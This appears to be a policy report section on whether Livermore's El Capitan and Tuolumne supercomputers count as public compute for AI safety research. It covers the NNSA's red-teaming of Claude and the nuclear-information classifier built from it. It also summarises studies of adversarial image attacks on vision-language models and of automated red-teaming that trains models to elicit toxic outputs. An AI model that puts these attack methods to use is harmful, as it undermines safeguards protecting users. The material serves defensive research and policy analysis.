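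The best-documented AI safety work by the NNSA is its partnership with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A private company cannot easily check whether its model can reveal nuclear weapons secrets, because most of its staff do not know them and could not legally be told them without a clearance. The partnership began in April 2024. That October, President Biden issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

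NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude, which means trying to make it give dangerous answers. Anthropic has not published what they found. The partners then built a classifier, an AI system meant to separate harmful conversations about building a weapon from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy.

The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a low enough classification level to share with Anthropic, which used it to build the classifier. To test it without either side sharing secrets or users' conversations, Anthropic generated artificial prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent the results back. The NNSA checked whether each prompt was labeled correctly, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

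The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, because the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed were its only errors and made up 3.8% of the whole set.

In a set of 300 prompts, that leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that flags none of them could still wrongly flag up to about 4% of harmless prompts in general. Even a much lower rate would matter, because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

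The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a portion of real Claude conversations. Events in the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. Anthropic has not published a detection rate or false-alarm rate for real conversations, so it is hard to say how well the classifier works outside the test.

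#### Did the NNSA use a supercomputer?

Anthropic's tests probably did not run on these supercomputers. The company describes the setting only as "a secure environment". Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, which summarizes a WIRED report, places the tests in a Top Secret cloud run by Amazon Web Services, on servers the Energy Department already had. This is plausible because experts typing questions into one model need far less computing than a weapons simulation.

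The NNSA mainly contributed knowledge. Its staff could recognise a dangerous answer, and the agency could decide which warning signs were safe to share. Without that knowledge, outside researchers would struggle to run this kind of test however much computer time they had. They also could not repeat this particular test, because neither partner has published the warning signs or the prompts. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

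### Training a model on three laboratories' data

The laboratories also want AI models of their own. Siva Rajamanickam, a Sandia researcher, says commercial language models often give poor answers to questions about the NNSA's work because they were not trained on its specialised data. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA's ASC office, says the agency will need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on classified data.

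Sandia led an ASC-funded pilot project to train one language model across all three laboratories without pooling their data. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes the method, called federated learning. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data. After each round, software averages the parameters of the three copies and sends the result back for the next round. By early 2026 the team had a working prototype.

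For this project, researchers from Sandia and Livermore used El Capitan to show that Torchtitan, a free training program from Meta, runs efficiently on large numbers of AMD GPUs. That could help an outside team train a model on Tuolumne, which has the same processors.

The project raises a safety problem that few other organisations have, because language models can sometimes repeat passages from their training data, and one laboratory's parameters might reveal some of its secrets to the others. The three laboratories had to sign a memorandum on transferring parameters and managing data before they could share anything. Research on how much training data a model reveals would be useful well beyond the weapons programme, but the laboratories may not be able to publish tests on their own models.

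### Mission's AI partitions

Mission, the next flagship, will add far more capacity for AI on the classified network through two of its partitions, Sandstone for training models and Starlight for running them. Each Sandstone node has four Nvidia Rubin GPUs with 280 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,120 gigabytes in total, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model of 500 billion parameters needs 8,000 gigabytes, or at least eight nodes, though the programme would use many more to finish training in a reasonable time.

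Los Alamos also plans to use Starlight for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human help. The 72 GPUs in each rack can work as a single unit with about 20,000 gigabytes of GPU memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 5% of that, leaving room to hold long documents or serve many users at once. Los Alamos has not announced the number of Starlight racks or Sandstone nodes, so Mission's total AI capacity can't be compared with El Capitan's.

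The laboratory published this timetable in June 2026:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2026 | Delivery of Starlight |
| January to March 2027 | Delivery of small early-access and test systems |
| August 2027 | Delivery of a system for testing software changes |
| September 2027 | Delivery of Ranger and Sandstone |
| March 2028 | Start of classified production |

The same document also says that deliveries will begin in 2027, which conflicts with the first date.

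If the timetable holds, Starlight will be at Los Alamos for about 16 months before classified production starts, but outsiders are unlikely to get time on it during that period. From March 2028, the weapons programme will award time through the same six-month campaigns it uses for El Capitan.

### AI safety papers from Livermore

Livermore staff publish regularly at the main machine-learning conferences, but few of their papers are about AI safety. The laboratory lists 20 papers for NeurIPS 2025 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025)), six for ICLR 2026 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026)) and ten for ICML 2026 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026)). About four of the 36 concern AI safety, judging mostly by their titles. One is about resistance to attacks, one includes red-teaming, one is about interpretability and one is about how uncertain language models are.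 Most of the others apply machine learning to physics, chemistry or biology, or make language models faster or more capable.

None of the safety papers found in five arXiv searches covering 2025 and 2026 credits a Livermore machine. The search terms were Tuolumne, Livermore Computing, Grand Challenge, and Brian Bartoldson and Bhavya Kailkhura, two Livermore researchers who work on language models. The searches did not cover Lassen by name, although it ran until September 2025, and they may have missed papers that mention a machine only in the acknowledgements. The laboratory's two strongest papers still show what this research looks like and how outsiders came to take part.

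#### Does more reasoning make a model harder to fool?

An attacker can make an AI model misidentify an image by changing it so slightly that a person barely notices. Researchers at OpenAI found that reasoning for longer helps language models resist many attacks, but helps much less when the attack is hidden in an image. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) suggests this is because reasoning helps only if the model has already been trained on something like the attack; otherwise, the model misreads the image and then reasons from a false description.

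They compared three similar models that can read images and text. One had no training against attacks, one had a little and one had a lot. Each model chose one of 30 labels for each of 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool AI systems. The table gives the percentage each model labeled correctly.

| Training against attacks | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-v1.5) | 38.0% | 44.5% |
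| Light (FARE-LLaVA-v1.5) | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy (Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5) | 62.0% | 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues report a statistically significant gain from reasoning for the two trained models but not for the untrained one, though the contrast is weaker than this suggests. Reasoning corrected a net 13 images for the untrained model and 19 for the lightly trained one, and only the second result met the paper's strict 1% threshold for significance. Two much larger models without special training gained less, 0.5 and 5 percentage points, on a harder version of the test with 1,000 labels.

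A second experiment gives clearer support. The attacker could see inside the model and adjusted the image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as calling a football a cube. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt that stated the truth and told the model to trust the text over the image, and they repeated the true statement up to five times. When the attacker was allowed to change the image a lot, fooling the heavily trained model took an average of 25 steps without the sentence and 63 with five repetitions. For the untrained model, the average rose only from six to seven. These averages come from just 12 combinations of image and question.

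The team also retrained only the image-processing part of a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. Long reasoning then made the model noticeably better at resisting attacks, whereas it had helped little before. This suggests that a developer could get much of the benefit from fairly little extra training. McDonald and colleagues warn that such training can make a model worse at handling ordinary images, and they tested mostly small models.

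Four of the five authors work at Livermore, and the fifth, Stanislav Fort, is an independent researcher. Livermore's internal research fund paid for the work. The paper does not identify any machine. Its retraining experiments ran on one node with four Nvidia H100 GPUs, which matches the nodes of Livermore's Matrix cluster but also many servers that anyone can rent.

#### Faster automated red-teaming

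*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) presents a general method for training language models and tests it on three tasks. One is automated red-teaming, in which a model learns by trial and error to write prompts that make another model produce toxic answers. Usually the GPUs generate a batch of prompts, then stop to learn from the results. In the new method, one GPU learns continuously while the others generate prompts and add them to a shared store.

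| Attacking model and method | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | Successful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, earlier method | 1 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 96.6% |
| GPT-2, new method | 4 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 94.5% |
| GPT-2, new method | 64 | 2.9 | 186 | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, earlier method | 1 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, new method | 8 | 5.7 | 45.6 | 98.1% |

The new method was about seven times as fast in the best cases, but it used more GPUs. With GPT-2 on four GPUs, it used fewer GPU-hours than the earlier method, but with the larger Llama model it used more. Its GPT-2 prompts were also less varied than the earlier method's, a drawback because a red team wants to find many different weaknesses. Using 64 GPUs instead of four made the prompts more successful and more varied, though still less varied than the earlier method's.

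Bartoldson and colleagues, who included researchers from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and KAIST, a South Korean university, thank the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) for computer time. NERSC is the Energy Department's civilian computing centre in Berkeley. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025), another Livermore-funded paper on language models, though not on safety, also thanks NERSC, along with Mila and a Canadian computing network. Livermore's researchers therefore use civilian machines for some of their AI work, even though the lab has Tuolumne.

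Some experiments may still have run at Livermore without being mentioned in the acknowledgements. The GPT-2 tests used Nvidia V100 GPUs, the type in Livermore's Lassen, but many universities also had them.

#### Was the supercomputer the bottleneck?

Neither study needed a supercomputer of Tuolumne's size. The biggest red-teaming run in the table took 186 GPU-hours, or about 46 hours on a node with four GPUs. One per cent of a year's computing on Tuolumne is about 96,000 node-hours. The published figures leave out failed attempts and early trials, which can use many times more computing than the final runs, but even 100 times the published computing would fit easily within that 1%.

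Outsiders can also check much of this work without Livermore's help. The models and images in the attack study are mostly public, and a research group could rent a suitable node. Livermore mainly gave the outside authors colleagues with funding and expertise. A large interpretability study of a trillion-parameter model would be a better use of Tuolumne, but none appears to have been published.

Livermore may do more in this area. According to the laboratory's *ML Theory*, its Center for Applied Scientific Computing has been studying large general-purpose models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler, interpretable parts. The centre's September 2026 newsletter covered trustworthy AI. The Energy Department also chose Livermore to lead ten projects in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that combines AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers,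 but the subjects the laboratory listed ranged from fusion to biology and did not include AI safety.

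## Should El Capitan be counted as public compute for AI safety research?

El Capitan should not be included in a count of the computing that outside researchers can use. The public owns the machine and the government runs it for a public purpose, but nobody can use it without a clearance and a project that the weapons programme wants. Part of Tuolumne's time could count, because outsiders work on it with Livermore partners, but Livermore does not publish how much.

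Whether El Capitan counts as public compute for AI safety research depends on how "public" is defined. Here, the term means publicly funded computing time that researchers outside government and AI companies can obtain to study AI safety and publish the results. People who define "public" differently can include El Capitan without factual error.

### What "public" can mean

Some people use "public" to mean publicly owned. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group at Vanderbilt University, wants the US government to build its own AI infrastructure. *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) quotes the group's definition of public AI, which covers "publicly-provided, -owned and -operated layers" as well as utility-style regulation of AI companies. The group's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) applies the term to government-led AI projects around the world. El Capitan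 is public in the sense that the government owns it, but government ownership doesn't mean the public can use it.

Others use "public" to mean serving a public purpose. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, collects several such definitions. The Mozilla Foundation, for example, wants public AI to favour uses that companies neglect, or that would be irresponsible to develop privately because they raise serious ethical or security concerns. El Capitan is public in this sense if keeping nuclear weapons safe without test explosions benefits the public, which opponents of nuclear weapons might dispute.

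For a researcher, the most important sense of "public" is public access. A group called the Public AI Network sets a strict standard, that everyone should have affordable access to the most important AI tools. No supercomputer meets it, because even the most open ones choose among proposals. El Capitan also fails the weaker standard that any qualified researcher can apply.

For their study, Davies and Vipra loosely define public compute as any initiative that uses government funds to give "particular groups" access to computing. Read literally, this includes both El Capitan, since weapons scientists are a particular group, and a university cluster that takes applications from anyone in the country. The definition therefore doesn't show what compute AI safety researchers have unless the reader also knows which groups get access.

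### Published counts that include El Capitan

The clearest example is a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) sorts about 500 machines by owner and labels a machine public if it belongs to a government body or a university. It lists El Capitan as the largest known public AI supercomputer, with 22% of the computing performance of Colossus, which belongs to the AI company xAI and was the largest known machine in March 2025.

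The label suits their question of how ownership of AI hardware had shifted. They found that the public share of the computing in their data fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. They distinguished ownership from access, since researchers can rent company machines through cloud services, but warned that the shift to private ownership reduces academics' access to the most powerful computing. El Capitan is an exception to that reasoning, because academics would have gained almost nothing if it had raised the public share.

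Epoch AI's updated *GPU Clusters* database lists El Capitan as having less than a quarter of Colossus's performance as of May 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that public-sector computing grows by a factor of 1.8 a year, down from 1.9 in the original study. The database still lists El Capitan's sector as "Public" and its owner as the Department of Energy.

The entry also lists El Capitan's users as "US Government, Lawrence Livermore NL, Scientific Research". Epoch AI explains that an entry usually describes a machine on the date it first became operational, which for El Capitan was 18 November 2024, when it was still on the unclassified network. "Scientific Research" was accurate for the next 119 days, but readers could take it to mean that scientists in general can use the machine. The database lists "Academia" and "Industry" among the users of Frontier, a civilian supercomputer at Oak Ridge,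 but it has no field for whether outsiders can apply, so both machines count equally as public.

In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of who uses AI computing, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These cover five leading AI developers, so they would not correct the impression about El Capitan.

*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) groups El Capitan with Frontier and Aurora, a civilian machine at Argonne National Laboratory, and describes the three as more capable than any other "public systems" in the country. It says El Capitan is mainly for nuclear weapons work, but that a portion "may support" unclassified science, as it says Sierra and Sequoia did. The best-documented unclassified work on Sierra and Sequoia took place before they moved to the classified network, and El Capitan had already moved there by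 the time the survey appeared in June 2025.

Policy writers also tend to group the national laboratories together. Lockwood, who has worked on supercomputers in both government and industry, calls the computing programmes of the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation "the closest thing to a national AI infrastructure today". CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* includes El Capitan and Venado among the laboratories' assets for work with AI companies. Both points are reasonable, since an AI company with cleared staff can work with a weapons laboratory, as OpenAI does on Venado, though an independent researcher usually can't.

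Some counts leave El Capitan out for reasons unrelated to access. The charts in Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) cover only Nvidia's GPUs, and El Capitan's processors come from AMD. Venado could be included under that rule because it has Nvidia chips, even though it is classified.

Other analysts start from access programmes and get quite different lists. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes US efforts through three programmes that give researchers computing time, none of them run by the NNSA. One is the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), to which government agencies and companies contribute computing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated that about 87.5% of the computing the pilot offered in its early days came from Summit, a civilian supercomputer at Oak Ridge with the same type of Nvidia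 GPU as Sierra. A government supercomputer can therefore supply most of a public programme's computing when its owner opens it. CSET had no reason to count Sierra, also a government machine, because the pilot did not offer it.

### Four tests

Public compute for AI safety research can be defined as a machine that researchers can apply to use without a laboratory host, with a stated amount of computing time to compete for, and on which they can study AI safety and publish what they find.

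| Test | El Capitan | Tuolumne | Civilian machines such as Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers apply without a laboratory host? | No | No, except universities in the NNSA's academic alliance | Yes |
| Can they publish freely? | Only after a classification review | Mostly, but Livermore asks to review work done with pre-release software | Yes, as far as the call for proposals shows |
| Is there a stated share of time? | None for outsiders | About 5%, for the alliance | 10% to 30% in one open competition |
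| Does the purpose admit AI safety? | Only if the weapons programme wants the work | Yes, if it suits Livermore's priorities | Probably |

El Capitan fails all four in practice, since even a cleared collaborator would depend on the weapons programme.

Whether Tuolumne counts as public compute depends mostly on how much weight one gives to the need for a host. Scientists routinely share equipment through personal collaborations, and Livermore's competitions have produced plenty of published work with university partners. Someone who considers this kind of access good enough could count much of the computing time those partners use.

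The requirement matters more in AI safety than in a field like astronomy. Safety researchers sometimes want to examine the claims of AI companies or government agencies, and a Livermore scientist may have no interest in such a project or prefer to avoid it. The laboratory also works with AI companies. If every project needs a willing host, Livermore staff decide which questions outsiders can study there, even if they never interfere with the results.

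Without a stated share, researchers can't judge their chances of getting time on the machine or plan around it, and analysts have no figure to include in a count of public compute.

### What the civilian machines offer

The Department of Energy's Office of Science runs the civilian supercomputers, including Frontier, Aurora and Perlmutter. Tourassi, writing for the OECD, traces the most powerful of them to a 2004 law that called for leading computing systems open to researchers in industry, universities, national laboratories and other federal agencies. The weapons programme paid for El Capitan to meet its own needs.

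One of the Office of Science's programmes, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, awards 10% to 30% of the time on each of its main machines. Researchers from universities, industry and government agencies can apply, and they do not need a sponsor in the department. The Department of Energy's *Call for Proposals* for the year from July 2026 estimates the time available:

| Machine | Node-hours |
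|---|---|
| Frontier | 20 million |
| Aurora | 16 million |
| Polaris | 1 million |
| Perlmutter, nodes with GPUs | 1.25 million |
| Perlmutter, nodes without GPUs | 2.25 million |

Frontier has 9,408 nodes, which could supply about 82 million node-hours a year if they ran continuously, so the 20 million node-hours are about 24% of its capacity. Scientists at the national laboratories also compete for this time, so outsiders get less than the full amount.

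In July 2025 the programme awarded more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects, an average of about 680,000 each (Department of Energy, 2025). The largest Grand Challenge awards at Livermore that year were 200,000 node-hours.

AI safety researchers would still have to make a case for their projects. The department accepts AI projects and wants to broaden access to its machines, but it does not mention AI safety. Reviewers judge proposals on research quality and on how well they fit the department's mission and national priorities. Davies and Vipra's classification is another reason for caution. They class the department's supercomputers as general-purpose facilities, which they consider good for scientific research, and list AI safety research as a strength of facilities designed for AI, such as the UK's AI Research Resource.

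The programme is also slow. insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) dates the last call to 21 November 2025. Proposals were due in late January, and the computing time became available in July. A team that wanted to test a newly released model would have waited more than seven months from the call, and the model would probably have been out of date by then. But any qualified team could have applied, and the rules and the amount of computing time were public.

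### The tally, step by step

Livermore Computing gives El Capitan's peak speed as 2.79 exaflops and Tuolumne's as 0.288, for a total of 3.08. The table starts with that total and subtracts whatever outside researchers can't use.

| What remains | Exaflops | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan and Tuolumne | 3.08 | 100% |
| Without the classified machine | 0.288 | 9% |
| Only time awarded to teams with outside members | Unpublished | Between about 0.5% and 9% |
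| Only time that researchers can apply for now without a host | None found | 0% |

Removing El Capitan takes away 91% of the total, and Livermore's newer peak figure for the machine gives almost the same result.

The range in the third row is wide because Livermore has published a figure for only one part of the share. The nine universities in the NNSA's alliance have about 5% of Tuolumne, or 0.014 exaflops, which is 0.5% of the total. Outside members of Grand Challenge teams and other joint projects add to that, but Livermore does not say what fraction of its awards involve outsiders, or how much of a joint award the outsiders use. The share must be well below 9%, because the weapons programme and Livermore's own scientists also use Tuolumne.

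Even the 0.5% is not really available for AI safety, because the alliance's time is tied to research that the NNSA funds.

The alliance is also why the last row includes the word "now". Its universities need no personal host, but the call to join it has closed. A looser rule could move the alliance's 0.5% into the last row, but the conclusion would hardly change.

Including Livermore's smaller unclassified machines would raise the second row by at most two percentage points and would not change the last row, since those machines have the same entry rules.

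### Why 64-bit speed is a poor unit for AI

The tally uses peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic because Livermore publishes that figure most consistently. But AI models mostly use numbers with fewer bits, and some chips gain far more speed from these than others do.

Pilz and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku, which score fairly close together on the 64-bit benchmark behind the TOP500 list, at about 0.56 and 0.44 exaflops. Eagle has GPUs designed for AI and Fugaku has none, so Eagle's peak in 8-bit arithmetic is nearly seven times Fugaku's.

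El Capitan shows a similar gap between precisions. It scored 1.742 exaflops on the 64-bit benchmark when it debuted. According to ScienceBlog, it reached 16.7 exaflops on a related test that does most of the calculation in lower precision and then corrects the answer.

Epoch AI tries to solve the problem by expressing each machine's speed in "H100-equivalents". It takes the highest of the machine's peak speeds in 32-, 16- and 8-bit arithmetic and divides it by the 8-bit speed of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The choice of unit greatly affects how El Capitan compares with Frontier.

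| Measure | El Capitan | Frontier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit speed on the TOP500 benchmark, exaflops | 1.809 | 1.353 | 1.3 |
| 16-bit peak, exaflops | 44 | 14 | 3 |
| H100-equivalents | 44,000 | 7,300 | 6 |

The last ratio is so high partly because, in Epoch AI's data, El Capitan's chips are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, while Frontier's are no faster. Both figures are correct, but a model that runs in 16-bit would get only the smaller advantage. Epoch AI advises treating H100-equivalents as a rough guide.

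Low-precision figures can also differ by source. Epoch AI gives El Capitan a 16-bit peak of 44 exaflops, while Livermore lists 18.2. Pilz and colleagues added up manufacturers' advertised maximum speeds for each chip, and Livermore may have counted differently. On Livermore's figure, El Capitan would match about 18,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic instead of 44,000.

None of this changes the 9% in the tally, because El Capitan and Tuolumne have the same processors and speed up by the same factor, but the unit matters for comparisons with other machines. At 16-bit speed, the Frontier time in the Leadership Computing Challenge is equivalent to about 31 million H100-hours a year. All of Tuolumne's batch nodes, running continuously, could supply 38 million by Epoch AI's figures or 15 million by Livermore's. A single competition on one civilian machine therefore offers outsiders roughly as much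 AI computing as Tuolumne could supply to all its users.

Peak speed at any numerical precision leaves out much of what matters to a safety team, such as whether the team's software runs on AMD processors and how long its jobs wait in the queue.

### The case for counting some of it

Government testing of AI models, such as the NNSA's work with Anthropic on nuclear weapons information, can protect people who never use a supercomputer. That work also closely fits Mozilla's idea of public use, since no company could responsibly have done it alone. If classified computers support such tests, leaving those computers out of an account of public AI safety work would understate what the government does.

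This is a good argument for counting the tests, but a weaker one for counting El Capitan, which probably had no part in the Anthropic work. To credit the government for classified safety testing, an analyst would need to know how many computing hours it used, and the NNSA has not published any figures. Classified tests also can't replace open research. Pilz and colleagues note that academic researchers have historically provided independent scrutiny of AI, but outsiders can't check the methods or results of a classified test.

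Companion systems such as Tuolumne exist only because flagships do, and their users benefit from software the weapons programme paid to develop. The programme deserves some credit for this in the history of open computing, but that is not a reason to count El Capitan as public compute. Outsiders receive the benefit as time on Tuolumne, which the tally already includes, so adding El Capitan would count it again at ten times its size.

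The weapons programme doesn't always provide a companion, either, and Venado left none of similar size behind when it became classified.

El Capitan probably helps keep Tuolumne on the unclassified network. Without El Capitan, the weapons programme might take over computers that are now unclassified. Tuolumne's network can't hold classified data, so the NNSA would have to move the whole machine to a classified one, as Los Alamos did with Venado.

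That protection is limited, because the weapons programme probably still uses some of Tuolumne's time for its own codes. Any time El Capitan preserves for outsiders is on Tuolumne.

Finally, the government could open the machines in an emergency, as it opened the laboratories' computers to COVID-19 researchers in 2020. This is realistic for Tuolumne if Washington gives a strong instruction.

El Capitan would be much harder to open, because it now holds weapons data on an isolated network. In a crisis, cleared staff could run urgent experiments for outside researchers, perhaps with time from the ASC executives' reserve. The report could reasonably list El Capitan as emergency capacity on those terms. But researchers can't plan next year's work around an emergency, and the Leadership Computing Challenge already accepts emergency-response projects on machines that need no clearance.

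### How counting it can mislead policy

The main danger of counting El Capitan is that it makes open computing look plentiful. If a congressional committee asking whether academics need more computing for AI safety were told that the government owns two machines at Livermore with 3.08 exaflops between them, it could reasonably conclude that the need is small. A briefing that began with the 0.288 exaflops of open computing, and explained that nobody can apply for time on that machine without a Livermore partner, would suggest the opposite.

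Counting El Capitan, a single classified machine, as public compute can also have a large effect on national and global figures. Pilz and colleagues' data for March 2025 include about 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, or about 75% of the dataset's world total. That implies a total of about 1.1 million, of which the public sector's 15% share would be about 170,000. El Capitan's 44,000 would be about a quarter of that share. This estimate is rough because the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing and the percentages are for 16-bit speed.

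Growth rates have the same weakness. Shu and colleagues estimate that computing capacity grew by about 18% a year at US universities and 43% at national laboratories. If the national laboratory figure includes El Capitan, some of that growth was not available to university researchers, and they have less computing capacity than the rates suggest.

Counting El Capitan does much less harm in comparisons with AI companies. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so El Capitan's 44,000 is less than 3% of it. Epoch AI also estimates that five large technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The public sector is far behind these companies with or without El Capitan.

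Ownership figures can also understate researchers' access to compute. A safety researcher with a grant can rent a few dozen GPUs from a company, which may be enough for many studies. Pilz and colleagues found that renting becomes prohibitively expensive for academics above a few thousand chips, even for short periods. Large open machines matter most for projects of that size, which are also the ones for which an analyst would be most tempted to cite El Capitan.

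Nobody appears to have documented a budget decision that relied on this mistake, so the harm is still hypothetical. A database could easily avoid it by keeping its ownership label and adding a field for how researchers get access, with separate values for classified machines, machines that require a host, and machines that award time through open competition. El Capitan would still appear as the largest US government supercomputer, but readers looking for computing time would know to look elsewhere.
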